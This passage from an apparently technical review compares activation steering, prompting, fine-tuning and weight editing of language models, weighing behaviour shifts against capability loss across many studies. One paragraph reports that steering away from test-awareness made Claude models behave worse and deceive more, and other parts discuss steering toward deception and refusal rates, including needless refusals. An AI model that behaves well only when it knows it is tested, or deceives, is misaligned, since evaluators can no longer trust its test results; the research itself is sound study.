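Auto Steer changed behaviour more than prompting did, but its accuracy was 20 points lower on the small model and 13.5 points lower on the large one. Sprejer and colleagues conclude that simple prompting gives the best balance. That is true of these settings, but the prompt changed behaviour very little, raising the behaviour score by 0.02 on the large model. The experiment shows that Auto Steer substantially reduces accuracy at its default strength, but not how much accuracy prompting would lose if it changed behaviour as much.

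The loss of accuracy varied widely between behaviours. When Auto Steer pushed the 8B model toward conciseness, accuracy was 60.8 percent. It was 33.3 percent for an emotional style, 32.2 percent for humour and 24.7 percent for an "educational and accessible" style, which is about the 25 percent expected from guessing among four options. Exam answers are already fairly formal and analytical, so steering tended to reduce accuracy least for behaviours the model already showed.

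The researchers counted a response without the required answer tag as wrong, so some of the lost accuracy comes from failures to answer. Coherence and accuracy had a correlation of 0.302 on the 8B model and 0.307 on the 70B model. Responses with a coherence near 1 were correct 30 to 35 percent of the time, and those with a coherence of 5 were correct 70 to 90 percent of the time. Sprejer and colleagues take this as evidence that steering disrupts the computation behind the reasoning as well as the wording. They may be right, but a correlation of 0.3 accounts for only 9 percent of the variation. Responses too broken to contain an answer tag can also raise the correlation, because they automatically score badly on both measures.

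### Fifty behaviours on one model

In *Steering Latent Traits, Not Learned Facts*, Bas and Novak (2025) made difference-of-means vectors for 50 targets, from double spacing to Albert Einstein, and added them at layer 15 of Llama 3.1 8B. GPT-4.1 scored the answers for coherence and relevance from 0 to 100. Average coherence was 49.3 with steering and about 88 with prompting. Average relevance was 44.0 with steering, compared with 78.6 and 82.4 for two prompted models.

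| Kind of behaviour | Trait score, steered | Trait score, prompted |
|---|---|---|
| Personality traits | 90.8 | 87.9 |
| Misaligned behaviour, such as deception | 71.3 | 69.4 |
| Characters, such as a pirate | 67.1 | 88.7 |
| Public figures | 51.4 | 89.1 |

Both columns are for Llama. Bas and Novak suggest that a steering vector can shift a disposition but cannot supply facts, such as the details of Marie Curie's life. Their explanation fits the pattern, but they tried only one layer, and another layer might have worked better for public figures.

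The average coherence of 49.3 is harder to use because Bas and Novak don't state which steering strengths went into the comparison with prompting. They searched strengths from 1 to 20, and coherence approached zero at the top of that range. The reported averages cover all trials, so 49.3 could combine coherent text at low strengths with incoherent text at high ones. In that case, it would be a poor guide to coherence at a sensibly chosen strength.

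### Steering within a capability budget

Someone who deploys a steered model could instead decide beforehand how much ability they are willing to lose, and steer as strongly as that allows. In *How Far Can You Steer?*, Deepanshu Raj tests whether this works on four open models with 7 or 8 billion parameters (two Llamas, a Mistral and a Qwen), using the same seven behaviours as Panickssery and colleagues. The study sets capability budgets of 1, 3 and 5 percentage points, each of which limits how far a setting may lower the score on any of three benchmarks. The procedure has four steps.

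1. **Build the vectors.** Raj computes a difference of means for each behaviour at each layer, then rescales the vectors so that all seven have the same length within a layer.
2. **Choose the layer.** A scan with m = 1 and m = −1 finds the region where steering works best. Raj then tries nine strengths from −2 to 2 in the nine layers around it and keeps the layer with the largest combined gain in both directions. The gain is the change in the average probability of the answer that shows the behaviour. Ability plays no part yet.
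3. **Choose the strength.** At that layer, Raj measures accuracy on MMLU, on science questions (ARC-Challenge) and on a test of choosing how a scene continues (HellaSwag). A strength is allowed under a budget ε if

$$\min_k L_k(m) \ge -\varepsilon$$

where $L_k(m)$ is the lower end of the 95% confidence interval for the change in accuracy on benchmark k. Among the allowed strengths, the one with the largest gain wins. Zero is always allowed.

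4. **Freeze the setting and test it on new questions.** The setting survives if the new behaviour questions show a gain clearly above zero and the new benchmark questions satisfy the same budget. If it fails, there is no second choice.

With four models, seven behaviours and two directions, there are 56 cases for each budget.

| Budget | Cases with a nonzero strength | Cases that survived | Survival rate |
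|---|---|---|---|
| 1 point | 24 | 9 | 37.5% |
| 3 points | 55 | 40 | 72.7% |
| 5 points | 56 | 43 | 76.8% |

The percentages exclude cases in which the procedure selected no steering. With those cases included, the 1-point budget produced a working setting in only 9 of 56 cases (16 percent).

Steering raised the probability of the intended answer by an average of 12.5 percentage points on the validation questions and 12.4 on the new ones. At the 1-point budget, 23 of the 24 settings kept a clear effect on behaviour, but only 9 stayed within it again.

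The other 15 may not have done real damage. Suppose a setting is harmless overall but changes whether the model is right on 5 percent of 1,500 questions, half of them for the better. The standard error of the change in accuracy is then √(0.05/1500), or 0.58 points, so the lower end of the confidence interval is about 1.1 points below the measured change. This harmless setting would meet a 1-point budget on any one benchmark only about half the time, and it must do so on all three. It would almost always meet a 3-point budget. Raj also acknowledges that sampling noise may partly explain why so few settings survive at 1 point.

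Models differed as well. At the 3-point budget, 8 of 14 settings survived on Mistral and 12 of 14 on Qwen.

Raj's other controls (vectors made from shuffled labels and random vectors with matched off-target KL) had average gains close to zero, like the random vectors of equal length described earlier. But the real vector stood out from nearly all of its shuffled vectors in only 72.5 percent of the 109 distinct settings. As in Luo and colleagues' test, shuffled vectors may sometimes have kept much of the original direction.

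### Abilities outside the budget

A budget that limits losses on one measure of ability does not limit them on others. Raj tested the settings chosen at the 3-point budget on GSM8K, a set of school maths problems that the model solves in writing. Accuracy fell by an average of 10.24 points, more than three times the budget. The test had only 64 questions, so each is worth 1.6 points. Only 14 of the 56 individual results show a statistically clear fall, but the average is still hard to dismiss.

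A likely reason is that mistakes can build up in a written solution, whereas the three protected benchmarks require only one choice per question. Perplexity on Wikipedia text also rose, by 6.63 percent on average. The increase tended to be larger when the added vector was longer relative to the residual stream (rank correlation 0.82).

The unfinished free-writing answers mentioned earlier all came from Llama 3.1, which left 7 of 24 answers unfinished when Raj steered it away from refusal and 5 of 24 when Raj steered it toward hallucination. Both settings had met the 3-point budget on the selection questions. Steering toward refusal didn't work in free writing either. The average refusal score was 2.51, compared with 2.62 without steering and 2.25 with steering away from refusal.

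### Choosing the strength for control alone

In FaithSteer-BENCH, Ding and colleagues choose the steering strength based only on control, then apply three thresholds, called gates. The control gate requires the target answer's average probability to be at least 0.70 and at least 0.15 higher than in the unsteered model, and it also sets limits on accuracy and variability. The utility gate allows general accuracy to fall by at most 2 points. The robustness gate requires the target answer to keep at least 80 percent of its probability under the worst of several changes to the prompt.

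These are the average changes in accuracy, in percentage points, for Llama-2-7B-Chat over eight behaviours. RACE tests reading, OpenBookQA science and GLUE language understanding.

| Vector | RACE | MMLU | OpenBookQA | GLUE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Difference of means | −0.3 | +0.1 | +1.0 | −0.4 |
| Main direction of variation | −20.4 | −14.4 | −16.3 | +3.6 |
| Trained probe | −9.6 | −5.3 | −5.4 | +0.4 |

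The vector that reduced the model's ability the most also steered it the wrong way on the hallucination questions, lowering the probability of the target answer from 0.59 to 0.36, while the difference-of-means vector raised it to 0.78. On the 13-billion-parameter Llama, no vector lowered the score on any of the four benchmarks by more than 4.1 points.

Ding and colleagues report results for all three gates when steering refusal on four models with the difference of means and the probe. On all four models, the difference of means passed the utility gate and the probe failed it. None of the eight combinations of method and model passed the control gate, and only the difference of means on Gemma-7B passed the robustness gate.

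That one setting passed because its control was weak to begin with. The hardest change to the prompt was to encode the question in Base64, which turns text into a string of letters and digits. The probability of the target answer then fell to about 0.5 in every model, which is what guessing between two options would give, so the models probably couldn't read the question. A probability that falls to 0.5 keeps 80 percent of its original value only if it started at 0.625 or lower. In the setting that passed, on Gemma-7B, it fell from 0.58 to 0.48. The utility results don't have this problem.

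The results from Ding and colleagues only weakly support the idea that steering does damage by overlapping with directions that tasks need. When the 7B Llama was steered for refusal, the probe vector lowered general accuracy by 11.25 points, while the difference-of-means vector raised it by 1.5. Ding and colleagues note that the probe vector overlapped more with a direction important for the benchmarks, but its cosine similarity with that direction was 0.086, compared with 0.078 for the difference of means. A difference that small can hardly explain a gap of almost 13 points.

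### Is prompting cheaper?

The broadest comparison is *Does Steering Break Your Model?*, which tests 23 methods on the 2- and 9-billion-parameter versions of Gemma 2. On both models, no form of activation steering expressed the concepts more strongly than the main prompting method without causing more total damage. That prompting method is a strong one because DeepSeek-V3.2, a much larger model, wrote a separate prompt for each concept.

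The figures below are for the 2B model and English instructions, with each adjustable method at the strength that gave its best overall score. Each grade runs from 0 to 2.

| Method | Gain in concept grade | Loss of relevance | Loss of fluency |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt written by DeepSeek | 0.96 | 0.11 | 0.01 |
| Prompt with fixed wording | 0.77 | 0.30 | 0.02 |
| A-PSR | 1.31 | 0.48 | 0.07 |
| Difference of means | 0.31 | 0.27 | 0.26 |

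A-PSR learns a direction at every layer and adjusts how strongly it acts on each token. It expresses the concept more clearly than either prompt but reduces relevance much more, so which is better depends on what the text is for. The difference of means is worse than both prompts on almost every measure, and it reduces fluency nearly as much as it increases expression of the concept.

Steering causes larger losses than the table shows when the instructions are in other languages. When the researchers gave the model instructions in Chinese, Korean, Italian and Spanish, the difference of means still gained 0.31 in concept score, but its loss of fluency rose to 0.58 and its loss of relevance to 0.61. The DeepSeek prompt lost 0.20 in relevance and hardly any more fluency than before. A steering strength tuned on one kind of input may therefore do far more damage on another, without a drop in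 the concept score that would reveal it.

Weak steering sometimes improved scores unrelated to the concept. Reversing the vector removed these gains or turned them into losses, so the gains depended on the vector's direction and were not a general benefit of small disturbances.

### Why the measured losses differ so much

*Analysing the Safety Pitfalls of Steering Vectors* (2026) found that accuracy on MMLU and on TriviaQA, a test of factual recall, typically changed by less than 5 percent under steering. That is a long way from the 20 points that Auto Steer cost. (One of the unsteered models scored only 22.0 percent on MMLU, below the level of guessing, and a model that is already guessing has little left to lose.)

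Steering strength is an obvious possible cause of the loss in ability. In *Steering Under Compression*, Bhandari and Wade (2026) steered four models toward longer or shorter reasoning, using vectors of length 1, and recorded the strengths at which the answers still ended normally. The last column shows the largest of these strengths divided by the average activation length.

| Model | Range of m without breakdown | Average activation length | Largest relative change |
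|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | −40 to 40 | 267.1 | 0.15 |
| Mistral-7B | −4 to 4 | 10.4 | 0.38 |
| Gemma-2-9B | −200 to 200 | 403.3 | 0.50 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | −6 to 8 | 9.4 | 0.85 |

The largest safe m varied by a factor of 50. The relative change varied by a factor of less than 6, which is still too much for a universal rule. Steering toward longer reasoning lengthened it gradually, but steering in the other direction shortened it by at most 12 to 30 percent before the models abruptly produced empty answers.

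Whether a test detects a loss of ability can depend on which tokens are steered. Bhandari and Wade found that MMLU accuracy stayed flat at every steering strength when they added the vector only at the last token, but fell from 0.80 to 0.36 when they added it at every token. Their MMLU test takes the answer from a single pass through the model, so last-token steering is applied only once. When a model writes out a solution, it is applied again at every new token. An unchanged MMLU score may therefore mean only that the test involved very little steering.

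In one study, researchers used GSM8K to measure how much ability models lost when steered. For sentiment, they compared models at a steering strength that produced half of the largest effect, or 30 to 40 percent of it in some runs. At that strength, three uncompressed models lost an average of 2 to 5 points. These losses were small partly because the researchers accepted an effect level only if the loss was less than 10 points. Compression can reduce ability more than steering does. Storing Mistral's weights with 4 bits each lowered its GSM8K score by 18 points before any steering, so a compressed model needs its own unsteered baseline.

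Choosing steering strengths to preserve quality reduces the loss, but some behaviours still can't be steered well. Subbiah and colleagues made vectors for 36 writing styles and chose strengths that kept average coherence at 75 or more. Bullet points, a formal tone and words in capitals worked well on both of their models. Rhyme, screenplays and tweets were among the least successful on both, and some vectors produced either incoherent text or hardly any of the intended style.

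Two steering vectors that each cause an acceptable loss of coherence can cause too much when combined. Adding two individually tuned vectors, after removing the overlap between them, reduced average coherence to 36.8 on Qwen and 56.0 on Llama. Scaling both vectors to length 1 and averaging them raised coherence to 97.0 on Qwen in one setting, but the average trait score was only 36.5 out of 100. Making a model both formal and sarcastic, for example, therefore requires tuning the two vectors together.

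Larger models may lose less ability when steered. Auto Steer harmed the 70B Llama less than the 8B one, and the vectors in FaithSteer-BENCH harmed the 13B Llama less than the 7B one. But neither comparison kept the relative size of the change equal across models, so the larger models may have been steered less strongly. Large models can still lose ability. In *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence*, one method kept Llama-3.3-70B within about 3 points of its normal MMLU score, but another lowered the score by 16 points when steering toward honesty. The second method corrects tokens whose activations fall below a threshold for honesty. On this model, neutral tokens also fell below the threshold, so the method altered text that needed no correction.

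### Beyond 70 billion parameters

Most of this evidence comes from open models with 7 to 70 billion parameters. Companies that build the leading commercial models can steer them too, and Anthropic does so in its safety tests. Its 2026 system cards, the reports it publishes with new models, describe steering Claude models to suppress their internal representation of being tested. The models then behaved somewhat worse, and deception increased more in one of them than it had in its predecessors. This is a change in conduct rather than a loss of ability, and it may not be damage, since a model that behaves better when it recognises a test should behave worse once steering removes that recognition.

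## For the same shift in behaviour, which method and training objective cost least?

The training objective seems to matter more than the choice between a vector, a LoRA adapter and an edited weight matrix. Xu and colleagues trained all three with several objectives. RePS and their own objective, SPLIT, gave better overall scores than ordinary fine-tuning in every case, while a DPO-style objective hardly changed the model's free writing. The differences between the three methods were mostly smaller and varied from model to model.

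### What each objective rewards

Each objective combines the losses on an answer pair into one number for gradient descent to reduce. $L_p$ is again the loss on the answer that shows the concept. $L_n$ is the loss on the other answer, which in the AxBench data is an ordinary answer without the concept.

Ordinary fine-tuning reduces $L_p$ and ignores $L_n$. This keeps the concept answer probable, which protects some utility, but it doesn't require that answer to be more probable than its opposite. For example, a model trained on favourable restaurant reviews can reduce $L_p$ partly by learning how reviews are usually written, which also makes unfavourable reviews more probable.

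A DPO-style loss looks only at the gap between the two. The version that Xu and colleagues tested follows a method called BiPO, which draws a strength m between −1 and 1 at random during training and minimises

$$-\log \sigma\Big(m\,\beta\,\big[(L_n - L_p) - (L_n^0 - L_p^0)\big]\Big)$$

where σ is the logistic function, β is a constant such as 0.1, and $L^0$ is a loss under the unsteered model. The square bracket is the change in the preference log-odds. Nothing here holds up the probability of either answer, so the gap can widen while both become less likely, as Razin and colleagues found with DPO.

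The loss can also be nearly zero while the concept answer is still very improbable. Suppose the answers are long and the unsteered log-odds of the concept are −100. If steering at m = 1 raises them to −60, the bracket is 40 and σ(4) is 0.98, so further training would barely lower the loss. Yet the ordinary answer is still $e^{60}$ times as likely as the concept answer. With one-word answers and unsteered log-odds of −2, the same change would raise the log-odds to +38, making the concept answer $e^{38}$ times as likely as the ordinary one.

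Wu, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Improved Representation Steering for Language Models*, make a similar criticism. An answer to a programming question that mentions the Golden Gate Bridge is very improbable under the original model, so a loss that keeps the steered model close to the original works against the steering. Their alternative, RePS (reference-free preference steering), minimises, for positive strengths,

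$$-\log \sigma\big(\bar L_n - B\,\bar L_p\big)$$

where the bars denote averages per token. B is the unsteered model's log-odds in favour of the ordinary answer, or 1 if that is larger. (The original model thus still plays a part, despite the name.) If B is 20 and both averages are about 1, the loss is close to $20\bar L_p - \bar L_n$. This is mostly ordinary fine-tuning on the concept answer, with a small push away from the other one. If B is 1, only the per-token preference log-odds count. So RePS protects the concept answer's probability most when that answer was improbable to begin with.

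RePS adds a second term for the reverse task. When training a vector, it removes the part of the activation along the vector and rewards the ordinary answer. Wu, Yu and colleagues also draw the positive strengths at random during training, so the vector or adapter must work at several strengths, not only at m = 1.

SPLIT, from Xu and colleagues, puts preference and utility into the loss as separate terms:

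$$L = \lambda_p L_p + \lambda_n L_n + \gamma \max\big(0,\; \theta - (L_n - L_p)\big)$$

The first two terms protect utility by keeping both answers probable. The last is a hinge penalty, which protects preference. It applies only while the preference log-odds are below the margin θ, and γ sets its weight. Below the margin, the whole loss equals

$$(\lambda_p + \gamma)L_p + (\lambda_n - \gamma)L_n + \gamma\theta$$

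so if γ is larger than $\lambda_n$, training makes the concept answer more likely and its opposite less likely. Above the margin, the penalty is zero and training makes both more likely. Unlike a DPO-style loss, SPLIT therefore stops asking for more preference once it has enough.

The losses from the earlier restaurant example show the effect. Take $\lambda_p = \lambda_n = 0.5$, γ = 2 and θ = 1.5.

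| Setting | $L_p$ | $L_n$ | Utility terms | Hinge penalty | SPLIT loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unsteered | 1.6 | 1.2 | 1.4 | 3.8 | 5.2 |
| Moderate | 1.1 | 2.3 | 1.7 | 0.6 | 2.3 |
| Strong | 3.0 | 4.0 | 3.5 | 1.0 | 4.5 |

The penalty alone barely distinguishes moderate steering from strong steering. The utility terms make the strong setting almost as bad as no steering.

### Three methods at one layer

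SPLIT trains directly on the losses used to calculate the preference and utility log-odds, so a test that used those log-odds would favour it. Xu and colleagues instead compared the objectives by having GPT-4.1 mini grade answers for ten AxBench concepts on concept, relevance and fluency. The overall score is the harmonic mean of the three grades. All three methods changed a single layer.

| Method | Objective | Gemma: concept | Gemma: overall | Qwen: concept | Qwen: overall |
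|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | none | 0.4750 | 0.4950 | 0.4500 | 0.4713 |
| Vector | difference of means | 1.1625 | 1.0550 | 0.9500 | 0.9950 |
| Vector | fine-tuning | 1.7000 | 1.4487 | 1.5750 | 1.5800 |
| Vector | RePS | 1.7000 | 1.5550 | 1.7375 | 1.6412 |
| Vector | SPLIT | 1.8500 | 1.6475 | 1.8125 | 1.6500 |
| LoRA | fine-tuning | 1.7625 | 1.5188 | 1.4875 | 1.3175 |
| LoRA | RePS | 1.7375 | 1.6525 | 1.4875 | 1.4013 |
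| LoRA | SPLIT | 1.7750 | 1.6412 | 1.7375 | 1.6362 |
| Local weights | fine-tuning | 1.6625 | 1.4538 | 1.5375 | 1.1287 |
| Local weights | RePS | 1.7750 | 1.6362 | 1.6875 | 1.4163 |
| Local weights | SPLIT | 1.8500 | 1.6225 | 1.7000 | 1.4325 |

The scores are reported to four decimal places, but the test is too small to support that precision. Each score is an average over 80 answers, from eight prompts for each of ten concepts. On Gemma, RePS beats SPLIT for LoRA by 0.0113, or a total of 0.9 points over the 80 answers. If all three grades for one answer fell from 2 to 1, the total would drop by more than that. RePS also leads for local weights, by a total of 1.1 points.

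SPLIT's lead for vectors on Gemma is larger, at 7.4 points, but still not decisive. If the scores of individual answers have a standard deviation of 0.6, the difference between two independent averages of 80 answers has a standard error of about 0.095, roughly the size of this lead (0.0925). SPLIT substantially outscores RePS only with LoRA on Qwen, where the gap is 0.235. The other two gaps on Qwen are under 0.02.

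SPLIT has the highest concept grade in all six combinations of method and model. On Gemma's local weights, however, its overall score is no better than RePS's, so it must have lower relevance or fluency than RePS there. Its higher concept grades may simply come from stronger steering.

A few rows have equal concept grades, so we can compare how much utility each loses for the same average shift. On Gemma, vectors trained with fine-tuning and with RePS both reach 1.70, and the RePS vector's overall score is 0.106 higher. On Qwen, LoRA reaches 1.4875 with both objectives, and RePS scores 0.084 higher. The gaps are smaller when the methods differ. Gemma's SPLIT vector and SPLIT weight edit both reach 1.85, with overall scores 0.025 apart. RePS-trained local weights and a SPLIT-trained LoRA adapter both reach 1.775, with scores 0.005 apart. These few matches are weak evidence, but they suggest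 that RePS loses less utility than fine-tuning for the same shift. They give no sign that a vector loses more than a weight change.

Local weight changes did worse on Qwen. Of the three trained methods, they had the lowest overall score with fine-tuning and with SPLIT, and with RePS they beat LoRA by only 0.015. Xu and colleagues' two other tests measure only the shift in behaviour, not the loss of utility that comes with it. On the psychopathy questions, most trained versions scored between 96 and 100 percent, compared with 50 percent without steering and 53 to 55 percent with a difference of means.

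The DPO-style loss, which Xu and colleagues tested on Gemma, scored 91 to 99 percent on those questions. On AxBench, its overall scores were only 0.56 to 0.63, barely above the unsteered model's 0.495, and its power-seeking scores were at most 0.06 above the unsteered level on a five-point scale. These results roughly fit the arithmetic above if the loss stops providing an incentive on long answers. Wu, Yu and colleagues had already seen BiPO fail on AxBench, where it never scored above 0.22.

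### How AxBench ranked the methods

AxBench (Wu et al.) compared a wider range of methods on the 2- and 9-billion-parameter versions of Gemma 2, using 500 concepts for each of two layers per model. These are the average overall scores of the main methods.

| Method | Average overall score |
|---|---|
| Prompting | 0.894 |
| LoReFT | 0.741 |
| Full fine-tuning (2B model, 20 concepts per layer) | 0.676 |
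| LoRA | 0.615 |
| ReFT-r1 | 0.543 |
| Difference of means | 0.239 |
| Sparse autoencoder | 0.165 |
| Trained probe | 0.098 |
| Vector trained by ordinary fine-tuning | 0.026 |

LoReFT trains a low-rank function that changes the prompt's activations. ReFT-r1 trains one direction both to detect a concept and to steer toward it. The steering methods performed worse than the prompts and fine-tuned models, even though only they were evaluated at the best of 14 strengths for each concept.

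Wu and colleagues also plotted concept grades against relevance grades as steering strength increased. Relevance fell with every method, but at any given relevance grade, ReFT-r1 had the highest concept grade of the methods plotted. This plot compares methods at an equal loss of relevance more directly than a ranking by best score does.

Wu, Yu and colleagues later trained vectors on the same four concept sets, again by ordinary fine-tuning, and averaged 0.650, compared with 0.026 in the bottom row of the table. That would have put the vectors above LoRA in the original ranking. The researchers drew strengths at random during training, which they credit with making it much more stable, and searched over 72 settings. Most of the apparent weakness of trained vectors therefore came from how they had been trained.

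RePS improved on ordinary fine-tuning in 16 of 18 comparisons in their study. It didn't produce a consistent winner among the methods.

| Model and concept set | Prompting | RePS vector | RePS LoRA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B, layer 10 | 0.698 | 0.756 | 0.798 |
| Gemma 2 2B, layer 20 | 0.731 | 0.606 | 0.793 |
| Gemma 2 9B, layer 20 | 1.075 | 0.892 | 0.631 |
| Gemma 2 9B, layer 31 | 1.072 | 0.624 | 0.633 |
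| Gemma 3 12B | 1.486 | 1.230 | 0.950 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 1.547 | 1.269 | 0.982 |

LoRA did better on the smallest model and vectors did better on the two largest, although LoRA acted at four layers and the vector at one. Every combination of method and objective had the same tuning budget, but the researchers suspect that a longer search would have helped LoRA. For vectors, the gain from RePS was smaller on the two Gemma 3 models, at between 0.01 and 0.04.

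### The reply on behalf of sparse autoencoders

AxBench is best known for the result that sparse autoencoders scored below a plain difference of means. Jørgensen and Hansen (2026), in *Steering LLMs?*, argue that this was largely because of errors in the feature labels, which a language model had written. If a label is wrong, steering with the feature produces the wrong topic and gets a concept grade of 0.

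They labelled features with tags, such as "baseball", that people put on posts in eleven Stack Exchange forums. For every feature and tag, they measured how well the feature's activity predicted the tag, then filtered the matches and kept the best 50. On the 9-billion-parameter Gemma 2, features from several forums steered about as well as AxBench's LoRA adapters, but not as well as prompting.

According to the rest of the title, sparse autoencoders "*can* outperform simple baselines". They do seem to outperform the difference of means, whose AxBench scores on this model were far below LoRA's. The evidence that they outperform LoRA is weaker, because Jørgensen and Hansen took LoRA's score from AxBench and did not train adapters for the new labels. Prompting also scored higher with the new labels than with the old ones, perhaps because the new ones were simpler, and LoRA might have improved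 for the same reason.

Jørgensen and Hansen also tuned the strength separately for each feature. They say AxBench used one strength for all features, but Wu and colleagues also chose a separate strength for each concept, using only five instructions. Tuning probably explains little of the improvement, because when Jørgensen and Hansen ran their procedure on 100 random features with the original labels, the scores were about as low as in AxBench. They call feature steering an exercise in "controlled damage" and expect it to be more useful in research than in products.

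### Subtracting one fine-tuned model from another

Fierro and Roger, in *Steering Language Models with Weight Arithmetic* (November 2025), build the contrast into the weights. They fine-tune one copy of the model toward a behaviour and another toward its opposite, then subtract one update from the other. If the two copies have weights $W_+$ and $W_-$, the steered weights are

$$W' = W + m\big[(W_+ - W) - (W_- - W)\big] = W + m\,(W_+ - W_-)$$

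As in a difference of means, the subtraction removes what the two sides share. Suppose training on favourable reviews changes two weights by (0.3, 0.5) and training on unfavourable ones changes them by (0.3, −0.4). The shared 0.3, which might reflect the format of a review, cancels, leaving (0, 0.9).

The method needs two rounds of training, which produce models $W_+$ and $W_-$ that both write good text. The steered model, $W + m(W_+ - W_-)$, is never trained itself, so even $m = 1$ is an extrapolation. The user has to find a usable strength $m$ by measuring output quality.

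Kunda and colleagues showed experimentally that a weight update can encode more of a behaviour than a single vector. However, their scores did not measure coherence, so they don't show whether weight arithmetic reduces utility less than activation steering for the same shift in behaviour.

Weight updates and activation updates can also be combined. Adila and colleagues trained the two together, but at first this was hardly better than either alone because both learned to use the same directions. When they forced the updates to be orthogonal, the combination beat the better single method by up to 3.8 percent. Their steering at the end of the layer also outperformed LoRA while using about a fifteenth as many parameters. These results cover only accuracy on the tasks the models trained for, so they don't show what the methods damage.

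### Turning a steering vector into weight edits

Activation addition pushes every activation the same way, whichever parts of the model normally produce the behaviour. Sun, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *Steer2Edit*, use the steering vector to find those parts and edit only them. The method needs no gradient descent. It first computes a difference of means v for the attention output and for the MLP output of every layer. It then treats each attention head and each MLP neuron as a separate component with its own weights W, and adds a rank-one matrix:

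$$\Delta W = \lambda\,\frac{v}{\|v\|}\,\frac{(W^\top v)^\top}{\|W^\top v\|}$$

For an input h, the change in the component's output is

$$\Delta W\,h = \lambda\,\frac{v^\top W h}{\|v\|\,\|W^\top v\|}\;v$$

$v^\top W h$ measures the component's existing contribution along v. The edit therefore amplifies this contribution if λ is positive and weakens or reverses it if λ is negative. It has no effect on inputs where this contribution is zero.

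To set λ, Sun and colleagues compute the cosine g between v and the component's output for its average input. Components with a small g get no edit:

$$\lambda = \text{sign}(g)\,\frac{\max(|g| - \rho a,\, 0)}{\rho(1-a)}$$

The constants ρ and a control the total amount of editing and how many components it affects. With ρ = 0.5 and a = 0.8, the threshold is 0.4. A component with g = 0.5 gets λ = 1, one with g = 0.3 gets 0, and one with g = −0.6 gets −2. Without the threshold, the edits changed every component and, on Llama 3 8B, reduced accuracy on unrelated tasks to zero.

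Sun and colleagues compared Steer2Edit with three forms of activation steering at matched accuracy on unrelated benchmarks. On average, Steer2Edit beat the best of them by 17.2 percent at refusing harmful requests disguised to get past the model's safeguards, by 9.8 percent on truthfulness, and by 12.2 percent at shortening the model's written reasoning. On Mistral, however, the method of Panickssery and colleagues reached a similar balance of refusal and accuracy.

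The edits also have a drawback of their own. The table includes AlphaEdit, a weight-editing method designed to edit facts, which Sun and colleagues adapted to edit behaviour.

| Model and target | Version | Target score | Accuracy on unrelated tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B, refusal | original | 49.9% | 35.5% |
| | AlphaEdit | 50.3% | 35.0% |
| | Steer2Edit | 88.2% | 28.0% |
| Llama 3 8B, truthfulness | original | 40.3% | 65.8% |
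| | AlphaEdit | 39.9% | 66.3% |
| | Steer2Edit | 53.1% | 62.7% |

A fall from 35.5 to 28.0 is a loss of about a fifth of the model's accuracy. Still, activation steering has a worse trade-off between refusing harmful requests and needlessly refusing harmless ones. The original Llama 2 refused 60.1 percent of prompts that sound dangerous but are harmless. When activation steering raised this to 65.8 percent, the model refused 60.5 percent of harmful requests. Steer2Edit refused roughly 28 points more of the harmful requests at about the same rate of needless refusals.

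The comparison favours Steer2Edit in two ways. First, Steer2Edit edits all layers, while two of the three activation methods steer only one. This matters most for reasoning length, which depended on many MLP neurons across the network. The two single-layer methods had almost no effect on it. The third method steers every layer, so it is the fairest comparison. Second, Steer2Edit was tuned with an initial search over up to 125 combinations of three constants and then a finer search, whereas the curve for the all-layer method came from varying its strength.

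Sun and colleagues also fine-tuned models on the examples that showed the wanted behaviour. Full fine-tuning gave a trade-off similar to activation steering's, and a rank-one LoRA adapter had almost no effect. The training sets were small and contained no unwanted answers, so the weak LoRA result may be due more to the training objective than to LoRA, which did well in Xu and colleagues' tests.

### What repeated edits do to a model

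A single weight edit may be harmless, but the effects of successive edits accumulate. Suppose each edit changes a weight matrix by 0.1 percent of its size. If 10,000 edits all point in the same direction, the total change is 1,000 percent. If they point in unrelated directions, it is about 10 percent, because the total of unrelated changes grows with the square root of their number.

Most of the evidence comes from studies of fact editing. In *Beyond Memorization* (2025), a study of medical knowledge editing, Llama models scored zero on both school mathematics and factual recall after 100 successive edits with MEMIT, and their output included random punctuation. AlphaEdit preserved most of the models' abilities after the same number of edits.

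*Spectral Characterization and Mitigation of Sequential Knowledge Editing Collapse* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) links this kind of collapse to a matrix's dominant singular directions, those along which the matrix amplifies its input most. As repeated edits gradually disrupted these directions, the model's general ability fell. Protecting them preserved much of that ability, even in tests with up to 20,000 edits.

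AlphaEdit protects inputs instead. It collects activations k that the edit should leave alone and builds a projection matrix P for which Pk = 0. It then applies the update only through P:

$$(W + \Delta P)\,k = Wk + \Delta P k = Wk$$

The projection leaves less room to edit. If the protected inputs all have the form (x, 0), then P keeps only the second coordinate. An edit for the input (1, 1) can easily work through that coordinate. For the input (1, 0.01), Δ has to be about 100 times as large as an unconstrained edit to have the same effect, so a method that also penalises large updates will do very little. This may be part of why AlphaEdit left refusal almost unchanged in the Steer2Edit comparison, although it also edited only one layer.

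The protection also has limits. *Latent Knowledge Scalpel* (2025) reports that AlphaEdit, like MEMIT, substantially reduced general ability when it wrote thousands of facts at once. *BetaEdit* (2026) extends this type of constraint to protect earlier edits too. With that addition, all the editing methods it tested still worked after 10,000 successive edits, without corrupting the model.

Claims that a method is safe for repeated use don't always carry over to other tests. *Multiplicative Orthogonal Sequential Editing for Language Models* (2026) introduces MOSE and reports that it preserves general abilities on Llama 3 8B. In *ManiEdit* (2026), Qwen2.5-7B scored close to zero on three language tasks by 500 edits with MOSE, and within 100 edits with two other methods. Both papers may be right, because the second used a different model and longer, free-form passages instead of short facts. Each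 paper also found that its own method did best.

Editing a smaller and more separate part of the model may be safer. *EngramEdit* (2026) changes only selected entries in a table of stored word sequences and penalises large changes to entries the model uses often. After 5,000 edits, the model kept more than 96 percent of its average score on six general tasks, though its score for recognising paraphrases fell further. The method works only on models that have such a table.

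These collapses matter for a model that receives many traits or corrections over time. A steering vector has an advantage there because removing it restores the original model, so its side effects don't add to those of the next edit. Steering toward a single trait takes only one edit, so the collapses don't show how much utility the model would lose.

### What a fair comparison requires

Ostermann and colleagues point out that studies mostly compare steering methods with each other or with prompting, and rarely with fine-tuning. The studies that include fine-tuning differ in ways that could easily determine the result.

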